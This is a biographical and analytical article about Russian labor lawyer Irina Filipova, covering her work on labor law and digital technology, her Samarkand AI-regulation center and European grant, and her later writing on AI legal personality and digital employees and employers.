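# Irina Filipova: from labor law to the law of artificial intelligence

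## Legal training, the labor law post and the first work on digital technology

Irina Anatolyevna Filipova is a Russian labor lawyer who writes about digital technology and artificial intelligence. She works at Lobachevsky University, the state university of Nizhny Novgorod. Her law faculty has offered master's students a course on AI regulation since 2020, and she wrote the course textbook, *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), now in a third edition. She also heads a research center on the same subject in Samarkand, Uzbekistan.

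Labor law governs relations between employees and employers. In Russia most of it is in one statute, the Labor Code, which covers hiring, working hours, safety, dismissal and much else. The Code protects employees, so a taxi driver who takes orders from an app without an employment contract usually falls outside it. In much of her work, Filipova considers who belongs under the Code.

### Degree and post

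Filipova holds the degree of candidate of legal sciences, the first Russian research degree in law and roughly equivalent to a PhD. According to a footnote on Darya Alova's staff page at HSE University, candidate degrees are at the doctoral level of the international classification of education, and holders can become associate professors. The higher degree, doctor of legal sciences, does not appear in any of Filipova's author notes from 2020 to 2026.

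Filipova is a docent, or associate professor, one step below professor, in the Department of Labor and Environmental Law. Docent is also an academic title, separate from the job, so she appears as docent twice in a single line of Lobachevsky University's programme for the Nizhny Novgorod Legal Readings (2021), a law faculty conference. The journal that printed her best-known early article on technology translated the post as "Assistant Professor", and later journals used "Associate Professor". In English the change could look like a promotion, but only the translation differed. Her 2026 author note lists the same degree, post and department as six years before.

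Little information is available about how she reached that post. No readily available source gives her first degree, the subject of her dissertation, or when and where she defended it. A university staff page or a profile on eLibrary.ru, the Russian index of scholarly publications, would normally give these details, but neither is easy to find for her. Searching under the spelling Filippova, with two p's, leads to other labor lawyers.

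Filipova's earliest traceable publication is a 2018 article in the journal *State and Law* on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Russia and abroad, which is listed in the references of her *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies* (2024). An 89-page book on AI and labor law followed in 2019. She may well have been a labor lawyer before she turned to AI, but the only evidence for this is the name of her department. It is unknown what, if anything, she published on labor law before 2018.

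### The European labor law project

In the same years the department had a Jean Monnet project, funded by a European Union grant under the Erasmus+ program for teaching and research on the EU. The project was called "European Labor Law: Protection of Human Rights", and its grant number includes the year 2018. Filipova was the main lecturer and contact person for a half-day seminar under the grant, according to Lobachevsky University's announcement *Effective Protection of Workers' Rights* (2020). The organizers planned the seminar for April 15, 2020, at the corporate university of the vehicle maker GAZ, for trade unionists, other employee representatives, civil servants and teachers.

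Three of the seminar's four blocks covered European labor law in general, working conditions, and discrimination. The other dealt with automation, robots and AI at work, European rules on them, and the new physical and psychological risks for employees. It is unclear whether the seminar took place, since it was scheduled for the first weeks of Russia's Covid restrictions.

A year later, in May 2021, Filipova moderated the project's round table on labor rights and gave a talk on how digital technology affects the position of employees. The other speakers included Nikita Lyutov, Olga Chesalina, Larisa Zaitseva and Elena Sychenko, all of whom she had cited in print the year before. Kirill Tomashevski, a labor lawyer then working in Minsk who later reviewed her work, spoke about draft changes to the Belarusian Labor Code. Neither document names the grant holder, so it is safer to call her a leading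 participant than the project's head.

### The argument of the 2020 article

Filipova set out her argument in *Labour Law: Challenges of Digital Society* (2020), published in the law journal of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state body that gave research grants, funded the work.

She starts from history. Labor law took shape in industrial society, and many of its rules assume industrial conditions. Following the labor lawyer A. M. Lushnikov, she holds that the type of economy largely determines the type of labor law. If the economy is now turning from industrial to digital, the law will have to turn with it. On its own this is a thin argument, since it gives a reason to expect change and no help in choosing which change. The choice depends on what is happening to the work, and here she lists five developments:

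- Electronic documents replace paper. Amendments to the Labor Code introduced an electronic form of the work book, the official record of a Russian employee's jobs, from January 2020. A federal law of April 24, 2020 then set up an experiment in which some employers keep all their employment documents electronically. Filipova was citing it a day later.
- Employers check on employees with software, scanners and sensors.
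- Chatbots and virtual assistants take over part of what employees used to do.
- Robots arrive in workshops, warehouses and services, including collaborative robots, which engineers design for direct contact with people.
- Software with elements of AI takes over part of management. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or dismiss workers.

She expected all five to spread because the tools were getting cheaper and better, and because the pandemic had given employers a reason to keep people apart. She observed that firms already using algorithmic management in the spring of 2020 found it easier to have their staff work from home.

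The article also cites a forecast from Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that 40 to 50 percent of existing jobs could disappear within about fifteen years. This forecast reflects the beliefs of its time, and Filipova cites milder views as well. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, for instance, expected machine learning to change the mix of tasks in many occupations without automating whole jobs. Her legal argument does not depend on Lee's figure, because a rule for employees who lose their work to software is useful to them whether they are half the workforce or a fiftieth of it.

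Filipova examines the law on monitoring most closely. Employees must work conscientiously, so employers may check that they do, and Russian courts have accepted the monitoring of office computers. On her reading, such monitoring was unlawful only if the employer used prohibited equipment, gave no warning, or watched things that plainly had nothing to do with the job. She thought these limits ineffective against newer devices, such as headgear that tracks brain waves and emotions. Another of her examples is a system that combines camera footage, internet traffic, trackers and outside databases into a digital profile of each employee, predicts the employee's behavior, and recommends preventive steps to the employer. A company can build such a profile even if it uses legal equipment, warns everybody and monitors only work matters.

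For a better test she looks to the European Court of Human Rights, which lets an employer choose an effective form of control provided it is the least intrusive one. Russian courts, as she reports from Sychenko's research, start from the employer's right to control and do not ask whether something milder would have done the job. (Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the comparison now has much less force in a Russian courtroom than it had when she made it.)

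Robots also raise more ordinary questions about hours and safety. A robot needs no sleep, sick leave or holidays, and the working day of a person who supervises a continuous automated process may have no clear end. A hacked or faulty robot can injure someone, and keeping up with a robot is a strain even when it works properly. Filipova therefore wanted safety standards for workplaces that people share with robots, and changes to the rules on working time and rest.

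Filipova does not adopt every idea that favors employees, though. Some lawyers had argued that an employer who monitors staff with AI should bear more liability for harm, even when the employee was at fault, because the system could have predicted the harm. Filipova calls this disputable and does not discuss it further.

### Three proposals, and one automated job

She mainly wanted legislators to introduce a duty to retrain employees whom AI replaces, limits on high-tech monitoring, and limits on using AI to analyze data about employees. She worked out the retraining duty in the most detail. For data analysis, she mostly pointed to legal models such as an Illinois law of August 2019 on video interviews. It requires employers who want AI to assess an applicant to first explain how the system works and which characteristics it uses, and then get the applicant's consent. She also wanted legal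 restrictions on systems said to recognize the emotions or mental health of applicants and employees.

Filipova's proposals would apply, for example, to a wholesale company that buys a program to replace a clerk who matches invoices to deliveries. The economist Michael Webb, whom Filipova cites, expected software to threaten mid-skilled occupations like hers in particular. The company would have to tell the clerk about the change in advance and get the approval of the employees' representative body before replacing her. It would then have to send her for retraining or help her find another job. If the retraining prepared her for a new position in the warehouse, working beside a collaborative robot, the company could create that position only with the consent of the workforce.

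The other two proposals would affect the same clerk earlier, while she still has her job. The company can check whether she keeps up with the invoices by counting them, so recording her screen all day would be hard to justify under the European test. A limit on data analysis could also stop the company from combining that count with her browsing history and camera footage to predict whether she is about to quit. Filipova did not draft the wording of either limit, so these applications are a reasonable reading of her sources.

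The retraining rule is also unclear in places. In the body of the article, she pairs retraining with help in finding work, but her phrasing leaves it open whether the employer may choose between them or owes both. The conclusion includes only retraining. She does not specify how long the training must last or what happens if the clerk fails the course. Deciding when AI has replaced somebody is harder still. If the program takes over 60 percent of the matching and the company cuts three of its five clerks, it is unclear which three the software replaced. Brynjolfsson's account of shifting tasks suggests that such cases would be typical.

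Filipova herself also raises an objection when she discusses automatic dismissal. She writes that some large companies, including Amazon, already dismissed people based on sensor and tracking data where the law allowed it, which Russian and European labor law did not. But she then cites the American labor lawyer Cynthia Estlund, who points out that rules making dismissal difficult and expensive give employers a reason to prefer machines in the first place. Similarly, a duty to retrain protects the present clerk by making her more expensive to replace, but it also makes hiring the next clerk more expensive, because the company may later have to pay to retrain that person too. It can avoid that expense by not hiring a clerk at all.

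Filipova has no full answer to this. She rejects holding back the technology by law, because a country that did so would fall behind the leaders and because Russian policy, including the national AI strategy of October 2019, aimed to advance it. But she hoped labor law could slow the change enough for people to adapt. The retraining duty looks defensible for that more modest purpose, since the employees who need time are the ones already in their jobs.

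Russian legislators do not seem to have adopted any of the three proposals as a rule about AI. Begishev and Tomashevski (2025), two legal scholars at Kazan Innovative University, write in their review article *New studies on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence and labor digitalization* that labor legislation in both Russia and Belarus does not address the introduction of AI into employment at all. They say this in passing while discussing a Belarusian book, and they do not go through the Labor Code provision by provision. Still, Tomashevski specializes in the field and would be unlikely to overlook a duty to retrain employees replaced by AI. Filipova had expected the question of monitoring to reach Russian legislators within a few years.

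### Who counts as a worker

The last part of the article concerns the subjects of labor law, the persons and bodies that can hold rights and duties under it. Filipova expected this group to grow, and she began with platform work, which is paid work arranged through a digital platform such as a taxi or delivery app. Drivers for Yandex or Uber were formally not employees and had none of an employee's guarantees against dismissal. The platform could rate them and automatically cut off their access if the rating dropped too low. She noted that Germany and Sweden had extended some labor rules by statute to self-employed people who depend on one client, while courts in the United States were deciding case by case whether a worker was really an employee. She predicted legislation on platform work within several years.

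She also proposed special status for people with complex neural implants, a view she explicitly described as her own. She imagined employees who could see in infrared or connect directly to machinery, and gave two reasons for treating them separately. Discrimination would be hard to identify because the same technology can restore a lost ability or add a new one. Colleagues would also face risks, since a hacker might break into the implant and its sensors might record confidential information. This was a remote concern for the Labor Code in 2020, and an odd one to place beside the taxi drivers, whose problem was already in the courts. But it shows that her interests already extended beyond the workplace software that most labor lawyers were writing about. By 2021 she had published a separate article on the regulation of neurotechnology.

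### The 2021 monograph

Also in 2021, Lobachevsky University published her monograph *The Impact of Digital Technologies on Labor: Guidelines for Labor Law*, which has nine chapters and 106 pages. The first chapter covers the digital transformation of work in general and the new needs for regulation it creates. The other eight deal with the effects of digital technology from the perspective of private and public law. Begishev and Tomashevski describe the book as a continuation of her 2019 book rather than a repeat. She draws on many of the same scholars as in the article, among them Lyutov, Lushnikov and Sychenko from Russia and Valerio De Stefano and Frank Hendrickx from Belgium.

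The two reviewers call it the first monograph in Russia to bring together research on how digital technologies affect labor and labor relations. The claim is probably right if read narrowly, but Filipova's own 2019 book had already dealt with AI and labor law. In her 2020 article she also mentions a 2019 monograph by P. E. Morozov, but it is about legal research methods rather than the effect of technology on workers. In it, Morozov argues that labor law scholars should use data mining in their research.

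The reviewers' main criticism is that Filipova covers platform work in only two pages and does not examine it in depth. They consider this a real gap because platform workers generally fall outside labor law and the topic has become one of the most discussed at international conferences. The criticism is fair, though it benefits a little from hindsight, since the Russian and Belarusian books they cite for comparison came out between 2022 and 2024. The brief treatment is still strange, because her article only a year earlier had given platform workers a prominent place. Their other complaint is that the half-page conclusion leaves out the findings and proposals in the ninth chapter, where a hurried reader is likely to miss them.

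The same review covers her textbook and describes her as one of the best-known legal scholars in Russia and beyond on AI and digital technology at work. This praise carries somewhat less weight because both reviewers have published with her. Ildar Begishev was one of her five co-authors on a 2024 piece about foreign legal thought on digital transformation. Tomashevski wrote *Metamorphoses of Labor Law Subjects in AI-driven World* (2026) with her and is the corresponding author on another joint article.

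## The research center in Samarkand

By April 2023 Filipova also headed the Central Asian Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Regulation (CARCAIR) at Samarkand State University in Uzbekistan. She kept her post in Nizhny Novgorod, and her 2024 author note lists both positions.

### From guest lecturer to head

The connection seems to have begun with a guest lecture. Samarkand State University reported that Filipova had taught its law students a class called "Artificial Intelligence and Law", much of it about digital technology in legal services. The university introduced her only as an associate professor from Nizhny Novgorod. The report has no date, but the numbering of the university's news pages places it before April 2023.

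The first firm date is April 10, 2023, when Filipova was due to give a 90-minute public webinar on the current state of AI regulation. In their notices for the webinar, Lobachevsky University and Samarkand State University both introduced her as head of the Samarkand center and author of an online course on AI regulation in Nizhny Novgorod. No readily available source gives the center's founding date or explains how she got the job, so it is unclear whether she was its first head.

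The center's size is also hard to judge. Its "employees" held a webinar in December 2023, but the university did not name them. The university's reports identify only Filipova as working there. When she won a European grant that year, her partners were Akmal Akhatov, a professor and the university's vice-rector for international cooperation, and Zokir Kuvandikov, an associate professor of law. Samarkand State University placed her and Kuvandikov in its Department of Special Legal Sciences. The center may have been little more than Filipova, with help from colleagues in the law faculty.

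### The European grant

The grant paid for a Jean Monnet project called "Artificial Intelligence Regulation: European Approach for Central Asia", which the center began in September 2023. Filipova already knew the Jean Monnet program from the European labor law project in Nizhny Novgorod. She had published an article that year on the European approach to regulating AI.

The European Union gave 30,000 euros to the project, which was a "module", the Jean Monnet term for a short university course about the EU. The grant was small even by local standards. In Samarkand State University's table *Erasmus+ CBHE projects*, the entry above it is a master's program in photonics with 672,200 euros. No readily available source breaks down the 30,000 euros. According to the university's reports, the project included lectures, webinars, a conference and a winter school, as well as several of Filipova's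 study trips to Italy.

The grant's end date is uncertain. The university's table lists the period as 2023 to 2025, without months. Jean Monnet modules normally run for three years, which would put the end in the summer of 2026. The last project event with a known date was in late February and early March 2025.

### The case for learning from Europe

Filipova opened the project on October 10, 2023 with a public lecture at the Samarkand law faculty. According to Samarkand State University's *Public lecture on the Erasmus+ Jean Monnet project*, she outlined the main problems in regulating AI and the solutions European legislation offered.

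The next month she spoke on the same subject in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The Samarkand university dates the event to November 5, while the host university gives 11 a.m. on November 15. The host's date is more likely to be right, since November 5 was a Sunday. The Samarkand university's headline calls the event an "international conference", though both universities otherwise call it a round table. It was closer to a lecture followed by a discussion, since Filipova is the only speaker either university names and her slides have the file name "Open lecture".

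She argued there that the EU claimed to be a leader in regulating AI, and that Central Asian countries should consider its experience when writing their own laws. According to Samarkand State University's summary, this would help them avoid unnecessary mistakes. Al-Farabi Kazakh National University's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation* reports that she also discussed how the European approach could work in Central Asia, and that the question of what the region would have to adapt to its own culture and economy also came up at the event.

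Her advice is hard to dispute as a general rule, since she was asking lawmakers to study the European rules rather than copy them. But there was little European experience to study in November 2023, because the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, was still a draft. Lawmakers in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan could learn from the arguments over its wording, such as how to define AI or which uses to ban, but they could not yet see which rules companies would find unworkable or regulators would fail to enforce.

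Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the Act on December 8, 2023. Twelve days later the center's staff explained the deal in the webinar mentioned above, which the university reported in *Webinar "Regulating Artificial Intelligence"*. In February 2024 Filipova spent two weeks at the University of Bologna studying European research on AI regulation. Samarkand State University's *Internship at the University of Bologna* describes her as head of the project and lists visits to Bologna's law faculty, library and Jean Monnet center.

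### Shanghai and the Chinese alternative

Filipova also spent two weeks at the Shanghai University of Politics and Law, which has a research institute for AI and law. She attended lectures and, at her hosts' suggestion, gave one to undergraduates on AI regulation outside China. Samarkand State University's report on the visit, *Scientific internship at Shanghai University of Politics and Law*, is undated, but its page number falls between those of the reports on the Bologna stay and on a conference in May 2024.

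In her article on Chinese AI law, published on March 20, 2024, Filipova thanks the Vladimir Potanin Foundation, a Russian charity, for funding a trip to China to study the subject. If that was the Shanghai trip, she made it before that date, probably in early 2024. Late 2023 is also possible if the report from Samarkand came late.

In its report on the stay, Samarkand State University remarked that China was challenging the EU's global leadership in AI regulation. This complicates Filipova's earlier advice in Almaty to study the EU as the model. *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), her article with the same main title as her textbook, goes further and concludes that China's claim to lead is valid, because China was the first to adopt binding rules on AI and they were already in force.

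She describes the Chinese approach as iterative and sectoral. The government issues a rule for one kind of system, sees how it works, and then adjusts or moves on to the next. Three of the rules she covers show the pattern:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let consumers turn the recommendations off and ask for an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects them.
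- Rules on synthetic images, video, audio and text, in force since January 2023, require providers to label the content and register their algorithms.
- Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are meant to encourage the technology while protecting national security and people's rights.

The recommendation rules also address the weak position of platform workers, a problem from her 2020 article. They require platforms to prevent discriminatory or exploitative working conditions for couriers and drivers.

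She saw it as a weakness that each rule covered a narrow area and China had no general AI law. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published a draft of one in August 2023. Under the draft, companies would need permission for activities on a "negative list" and would only have to register the rest. But as she points out, the draft did not include the list, so a company could not tell from it whether it needed permission.

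Filipova recommends studying China for much the same reason she had given for studying Europe, because its experience shows "the correctness or faults of possible regulatory options". The argument was stronger for China at that time, since the Chinese rules already applied to companies, while the EU's Act did not enter into force until August 2024. But the Act was broader and would cover in one law much of what China was regulating piece by piece, so a Central Asian ministry could reasonably have wanted to learn from both.

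### The conference of May 2024

The center's largest documented event was the conference "Artificial Intelligence and Law: Experience of Europe and Asia", held on May 16, 2024 under the European grant. Filipova moderated both round tables. The first was on AI and human rights, with one half on regulation and the use of AI in public administration and the courts, and the other on how AI is changing the legal status of the individual. The second was on work, education and business, although the program has no separate part for business.

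The program for Filipova's conference names 35 speakers at the two round tables, 17 of them online:

| Country | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Russia | 28 |
| Belarus | 3 |
| Kazakhstan | 3 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 |

None of the speakers came from an EU country. The only Uzbek participants on the program were Akhatov, who opened the conference, and two discussants, Kuvandikov and a partner in a Tashkent law firm. Samarkand State University's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* gives a rather different impression, with legal scholars from "Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries", although four-fifths of the speakers came from one of those other countries.

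The conference was also less about Europe than its title and funding suggest. Only one talk has the EU in its title, and it was about how digitalization affects collective bargaining there. But the university says participants reviewed the EU's experience, and some speakers may have covered it in talks with more general titles.

The session on work was close to Filipova's own research. Larisa Zaitseva, who had also spoken at the 2021 round table in Nizhny Novgorod, discussed AI and employees' personal data. Another speaker from Tyumen discussed AI in hiring and dismissal, and a doctoral student from Astana discussed taxi apps in Kazakhstan. The participants were due to visit the center the next day.

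### Summer schools, a debate and a winter school

In July 2024 Filipova attended two summer schools in Italy, this time as a student. In Florence, professors from Bologna, Leuven and Pittsburgh taught AI models of legal reasoning, the use of AI to predict legal outcomes, and the main provisions of the AI Act, which the EU had just adopted. The University of Catania ran the second school, in Sicily, on AI in forensic science and criminology. According to Samarkand State University's *Participation in research summer schools on artificial intelligence and law*, she attended both for the Jean Monnet project. The Florence school was more clearly relevant to the project than the one on forensic science, although the AI Act also regulates police use of AI.

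She soon began teaching the new Act, giving a public lecture in Samarkand in September and another in October to students in Astana, where she also spoke at a conference on labor law and AI. Samarkand State University's *Participation in the conference and open lecture on regulation of artificial intelligence* lists some of the issues at that conference, including changes in employees' status and the greater power that AI gives employers.

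On December 2, 2024, the center held a webinar for students from Astana, Samarkand and Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan. Filipova explained the AI Act, and the students then debated whether regulation should be "hard", as in the EU, or "soft". This was a better question than whether to learn from Europe, because the students had to decide how much of the European model they wanted. Samarkand State University's *Webinar and debates on the regulation of artificial intelligence* does not record which side did better or what Filipova thought.

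Early in 2025 she spent another two weeks in Italy, at Mercatorum University in Rome and the University of Bari. Samarkand State University's *Internship under the ERASMUS+ Jean Monnet project* describes the highlight as a seminar on digital assets in Asia at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonize private law between countries. The winter school on AI regulation followed in Samarkand in late February and early March. Samarkand State University's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Is a Relevant Issue* reports that the school's students also attended an international round table on European and Asian experience, but it doesn't give the number of students or the curriculum.

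The center's known output is mostly teaching. It does not appear to have published a report series or a draft law. Apart from Uzbek translations of Filipova's textbook on AI regulation, the publication most clearly connected with it is the China article, which she signed with both affiliations. The *Journal of Digital Technologies and Law*, which published the article, lists her under Uzbekistan as the center's head.

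### Uzbek and Kazakh law

There is no sign that the center influenced Uzbek law. Uzbekistan legislated on AI during Filipova's project or soon after it. A group of deputies introduced the bill, which required labels on AI-generated material, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan develops draft law on artificial intelligence regulation*. The Senate approved amendments that define AI, set out the duties of a responsible state body and penalize the misuse of AI to process or spread personal data, as Asia-Plus reported in *Uzbekistan to penalize abuse of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster lists effective dates of January 21, 2026, for the law and June 17 for a ministerial order on AI ethics. No readily available account of either mentions CARCAIR or Filipova.

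The closest thing to a link is a line in the university's report on the May 2024 conference, which mentions proposals to amend "the current legislation". It does not specify the proposals or the country. Many of the speakers were Russian, so some of the proposals may well have concerned Russian law. The list of participants does not suggest a direct route to Uzbek lawmakers either. Legislative research institutes in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had staff on the program, but no Uzbek ministry, parliamentary body or institute of that kind did.

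Westminster International University in Tashkent also teaches European AI law with EU funding. Its *EUREGIA Jean Monnet Chair Project* covers the AI Act and EU data protection law. Even if an Uzbek statute clearly borrowed from European law, that would therefore be weak evidence of Filipova's influence.

Kazakhstan came closer to the course she had recommended in Almaty. On November 17, 2025, it adopted a separate AI law, which Yekaterina Khamidullina, writing for the legal directory Chambers, calls the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, which includes Russia. The EU's AI Act notably influenced the draft, according to Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*. Again, nothing connects this with Filipova's lectures, and Kazakh officials could read the Act themselves. The same analysis criticizes the draft for omitting the Act's distinction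 between personal and professional use of AI, which could make the law harder to apply. A closer reading of the Act might have prevented this omission.

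## Joint papers on AI as employee or employer, and her present role

In June 2023, Filipova and Vadim Koroteev, a fourth-year law student in Nizhny Novgorod, published *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, an article on whether AI could ever be a subject of law, with its own rights and duties, or would remain an object that people own and use. They favored keeping AI an object for the time being, with a limited exception. By 2026, Filipova was writing about AI systems as future employees and employers.

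Her position changed less than this suggests. In both cases she thought full legal status would have to wait for strong AI, meaning AI with abilities comparable to a human's. In the later work she writes much more about what the law might look like after that.

### Object, person or "electronic agent"

Filipova and Koroteev start from current law, under which every country treats AI as somebody's property. In Russia a robot is legally a thing, and an AI system without a body gets effective copyright protection only if lawyers treat it as a computer program. Filipova and Koroteev also think it makes sense to class advanced systems as a "source of increased danger". Russian civil law uses this category for things like cars, and the owner generally has to pay for harm even when not at fault.

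But they doubted that these rules would be enough for long. AI systems were becoming more independent, which made it harder to say who should pay for the harm they cause. It was also unclear who should own a creative work made with little human contribution.

They sorted the existing proposals for giving AI legal personality into three models:

- The individual model gives AI a status close to a human being's. Its supporters have proposed rights such as access to electricity and protection of the system's code from interference.
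- The collective model treats AI like a company, which becomes a legal person when the state registers it.
- The gradient model gives an AI system a limited set of rights and duties for particular purposes.

They rejected the individual model as legally unrealistic. Their best argument is that consciousness does not determine legal status. Small children are conscious, but the law limits their legal capacity, and a person in a coma keeps full legal personality. If consciousness were the test, a state could use it to strip people of their rights.

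The collective model has the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide whether a machine is conscious. Its weakness, in their view, is that people make every decision of a company, while an AI system may act without any human decision.

Filipova and Koroteev thought the gradient model had the best chance. Within it they preferred the "electronic agent", a quasi-subject that has some rights and duties without being a full subject of law. The investor Dmitry Grishin had proposed a similar idea in a Russian bill of 2016, which failed. It would have let an owner make a robot an agent with its own property, from which it would meet its obligations. Filipova and Koroteev wanted to include software as well as robots, and said a human must ultimately answer for what the agent does. They thought it premature to create "electronic persons", an entirely new category of subject, at least until strong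 AI exists.

That last condition is a little awkward, because they expected strong AI to be conscious and had just argued that consciousness was a bad test. Perhaps they were thinking more of its abilities. Filipova's 2026 article mentions only abilities, which avoids the problem.

In her 2024 article on AI, robots and neurotechnology, Filipova defines an AI system as an artificial system that makes decisions rationally, creatively and autonomously, and that can act in virtual space and affect the physical world. Many robots do not meet this definition, because the first generation only follows a fixed program and the next only adapts to its surroundings, while much AI has no physical body.

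This matters for legal status because in 2017 the European Parliament had suggested electronic personality specifically for robots. Filipova thought lawmakers would have to pay more attention to software, since nobody can physically isolate it and it might take control of less capable robots.

She did not think existing systems were close to being subjects of law. She compared the gap between them and "real" AI to the gap between cyanobacteria and humans. But she saw 2023 as a big step forward and expected a public debate within a few years on whether to limit the development of AI as well as its use. International bodies were already discussing such limits for neurotechnology, which she thought would eventually join people and AI into a hybrid intelligence.

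### Why a platform is not an employer today

Filipova's main co-author on AI at work is Kirill Tomashevski, who holds the higher degree of doctor of legal sciences. Their article in the *Kutafin Law Review*, funded by the Russian Science Foundation, came out on April 6, 2026. It begins with platform work, which made up 4.6 percent of Russian employment in 2023, according to official figures.

Tomashevski and Filipova hold that an employer must have legal personality and an employment relationship with at least one person. A delivery app is a computer program, so it has no legal personality. The employer, if there is one, is the person or company that owns the app, runs it and uses it in a business. Courts that reclassify platform work as employment often name a partner of the platform's operator as the employer, because the partner deals with the worker directly.

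The authors would accept that a platform worker is an employee if the work is systematic, the worker depends economically on regular pay through one platform, and the operator or its partner exercises some control through algorithms.

Tomashevski and Filipova say that laws and platforms vary too much for a definitive answer on whether a platform is an employer. Some of the disagreement is only about what "platform" means. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work defines a digital labor platform as a person or company that provides the service, so a platform can be an employer under it, while Tomashevski and Filipova use the word for the software. A German court and a Russian court could therefore hold the same delivery company responsible and still give opposite answers on whether "the platform" is the employer.

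A harder problem is that several companies may share an employer's functions. Tomashevski and Filipova describe a 2016 proposal by Jeremias Prassl and Martin Risak to identify the employer by functions such as hiring and dismissing workers, paying them and managing the business. A courier could then have more than one employer. Tomashevski and Filipova do not build on the idea, which is a pity because it would suit apps that hire through partner firms.

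### Digital employees and digital employers

The two authors expect the law to need new subjects as AI improves. Strong AI may arrive within five years, they write, and the law may then have to recognize two new kinds of participant:

- A digital employee is an AI system with agency that carries out work tasks automatically in a virtual environment and may later gain legal personality. It works autonomously for long periods, has intellectual abilities comparable to a human's, connects with other AI agents and is easy for people to deal with.
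- A digital employer is a company or a digital labor platform that uses AI to automate recruitment, management and pay. It deals with its human and digital employees in a virtual environment.

They see "embodied virtual agents" as the most likely digital employees. These are AI characters that act on their own in virtual or augmented reality, unlike avatars, which people control. Recognition would come first in civil law, then in labor law. It would require at least strong AI and possibly superintelligence. That is a wide range, and they do not explain what would settle the matter.

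They attribute the five-year forecast to unnamed experts. (The 2023 article had cited a Reddit post about a prediction of strong AI within 18 months.) Still, the five-year forecast looks reasonable at the end of 2026, given how quickly AI has improved.

The inference from ability to legal status is weaker. An AI system that matches invoices as well as a clerk does not obviously need a wage, a weekend or protection from dismissal, which are the main things labor law provides. The authors list what a digital employee can do, but not its pay, hours or grounds for dismissal.

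They are more specific about employees with complex neural implants, for whom Filipova had proposed a special status in 2020. These employees would have the right to keep and control their devices, unless these were illegal or dangerous. They would also have a duty not to endanger colleagues with them or spread confidential information the devices had picked up. This part is easier to justify because the employees are people with obvious interests to protect.

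The definition of a digital employer also covers two very different cases, a company that has automated its whole personnel department and the software itself. The company is already a legal person, so only the software would need a new status.

It is not entirely clear how soon Filipova and Tomashevski want legislation. *The Concept of a Digital Employment Relationship*, published in December 2025, proposed adding rules on digital employment to labor legislation. In the 2026 article, they say they are not seeking immediate amendments and want to start a scholarly debate. They probably held the same position in both papers and meant the new rules for a later stage, since the *Kutafin Law Review* had accepted the 2026 article on October 30, 2025, before the December paper appeared.

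### A courier and an algorithm

Suppose a courier in Nizhny Novgorod delivers food six days a week through one app. After he is late several times, his rating falls and the software blocks his account without a manager reviewing the case.

His first difficulty under present Russian law is that he may never have been an employee. A federal law of July 31, 2025 on the platform economy treats the relationship between a platform's operator and its workers as a civil contract. Unless a court rules otherwise, blocking his account only ends or suspends that contract, and he has none of an employee's protection against dismissal.

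The courier could still ask a court to recognize him as an employee. *The Federal Law on the Platform Economy* (2026), a labor-law article on the statute, argues that platform work resembles employment despite its civil-law label. The courier would have a good case under the test that Tomashevski and Filipova propose, since he works steadily, depends on one app and takes instructions from its algorithm. But the company could point to the wording of the 2025 law, so it is hard to say who would win.

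If the courier won, his employer would be the operator or its partner firm. That company would need a lawful ground for dismissing him, and it could not avoid liability by blaming the software. Tomashevski and Filipova write that most countries hold the employer who introduced an AI system, rather than its developer, liable for discrimination by its algorithm. They discuss only discrimination here, but the same reasoning should apply to an unfair dismissal. The court could then order the company to take the courier back and pay his lost wages.

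Under the authors' proposal, the result depends on who the digital employer is. If it is the delivery company, the courier sues the same company as before. He may find it easier to prove that he was an employee, although the definition does not guarantee it.

If the law has recognized the platform itself, the courier's employer is an AI system. The authors expect the law to divide liability between such a system and the company in whose interest it operates. They do not say in what proportion, or where the system's money would come from. Suppose the court awards the courier 300,000 rubles and assigns half of it to the platform. If the platform has no property, he collects only 150,000 unless the company must cover the rest. Even if the platform has its own funds, the company has a reason to keep them small.

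So the courier could be worse off than if he had won under present law. The simplest remedy would be to keep the company liable for the whole sum, in line with the 2023 article's rule that a human ultimately answers for an electronic agent. Tomashevski and Filipova expect operators to keep ultimate control over their platforms, which is a good reason to hold them liable.

### Is the operator's liability enough?

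The usual argument for giving AI legal personality is that nobody else may be at fault. When a system learns and makes decisions no one planned, an injured person may be unable to prove that the operator or developer did anything wrong. Tomashevski and Filipova similarly explain the European Parliament's 2017 proposal as a way to hold robots responsible for harm, such as an accident with a driverless vehicle.

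But this gap exists only where liability requires fault. The rule on sources of increased danger, which Filipova and Koroteev thought suitable for advanced AI, already makes owners pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Making the AI an employee would not add much either. Russian civil law requires employers to pay for harm their employees cause at work, so the same company would pay.

*Problems of Recognizing the Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Russian article on employment relations, takes the opposite view to Filipova's and concludes that AI cannot have legal personality in this field. It proposes that labor legislation presume the employer liable for decisions made by AI. Employers and software developers would also have to certify the digital safety protocols of their systems. Such a presumption could help the courier more than a new defendant would, because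 he has no practical way to find out how the algorithm reached its decision.

The article is not a direct answer to Filipova, and she and Tomashevski do not reply to it in 2026. They do mention a 2016 study for the European Parliament, whose experts opposed making robots legal subjects because this would put natural and artificial intelligence on the same level. Filipova and Tomashevski respond only that the debate continues and will intensify as AI develops.

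One of the better objections appears in Filipova's own work. She and Koroteev cite a warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that creating new legal persons may come at the expense of existing ones, and they call the warning fair. The courier who can collect only half his award is an example.

Liability alone is a weak reason to give AI legal personality. The case might be stronger if AI systems had to own property or make contracts for themselves, or if they turned out to have interests that deserved protection. The 2026 article does not develop either argument. Tomashevski and Filipova accept that AI is currently a legal object everywhere and that employers are responsible for the algorithms they use.

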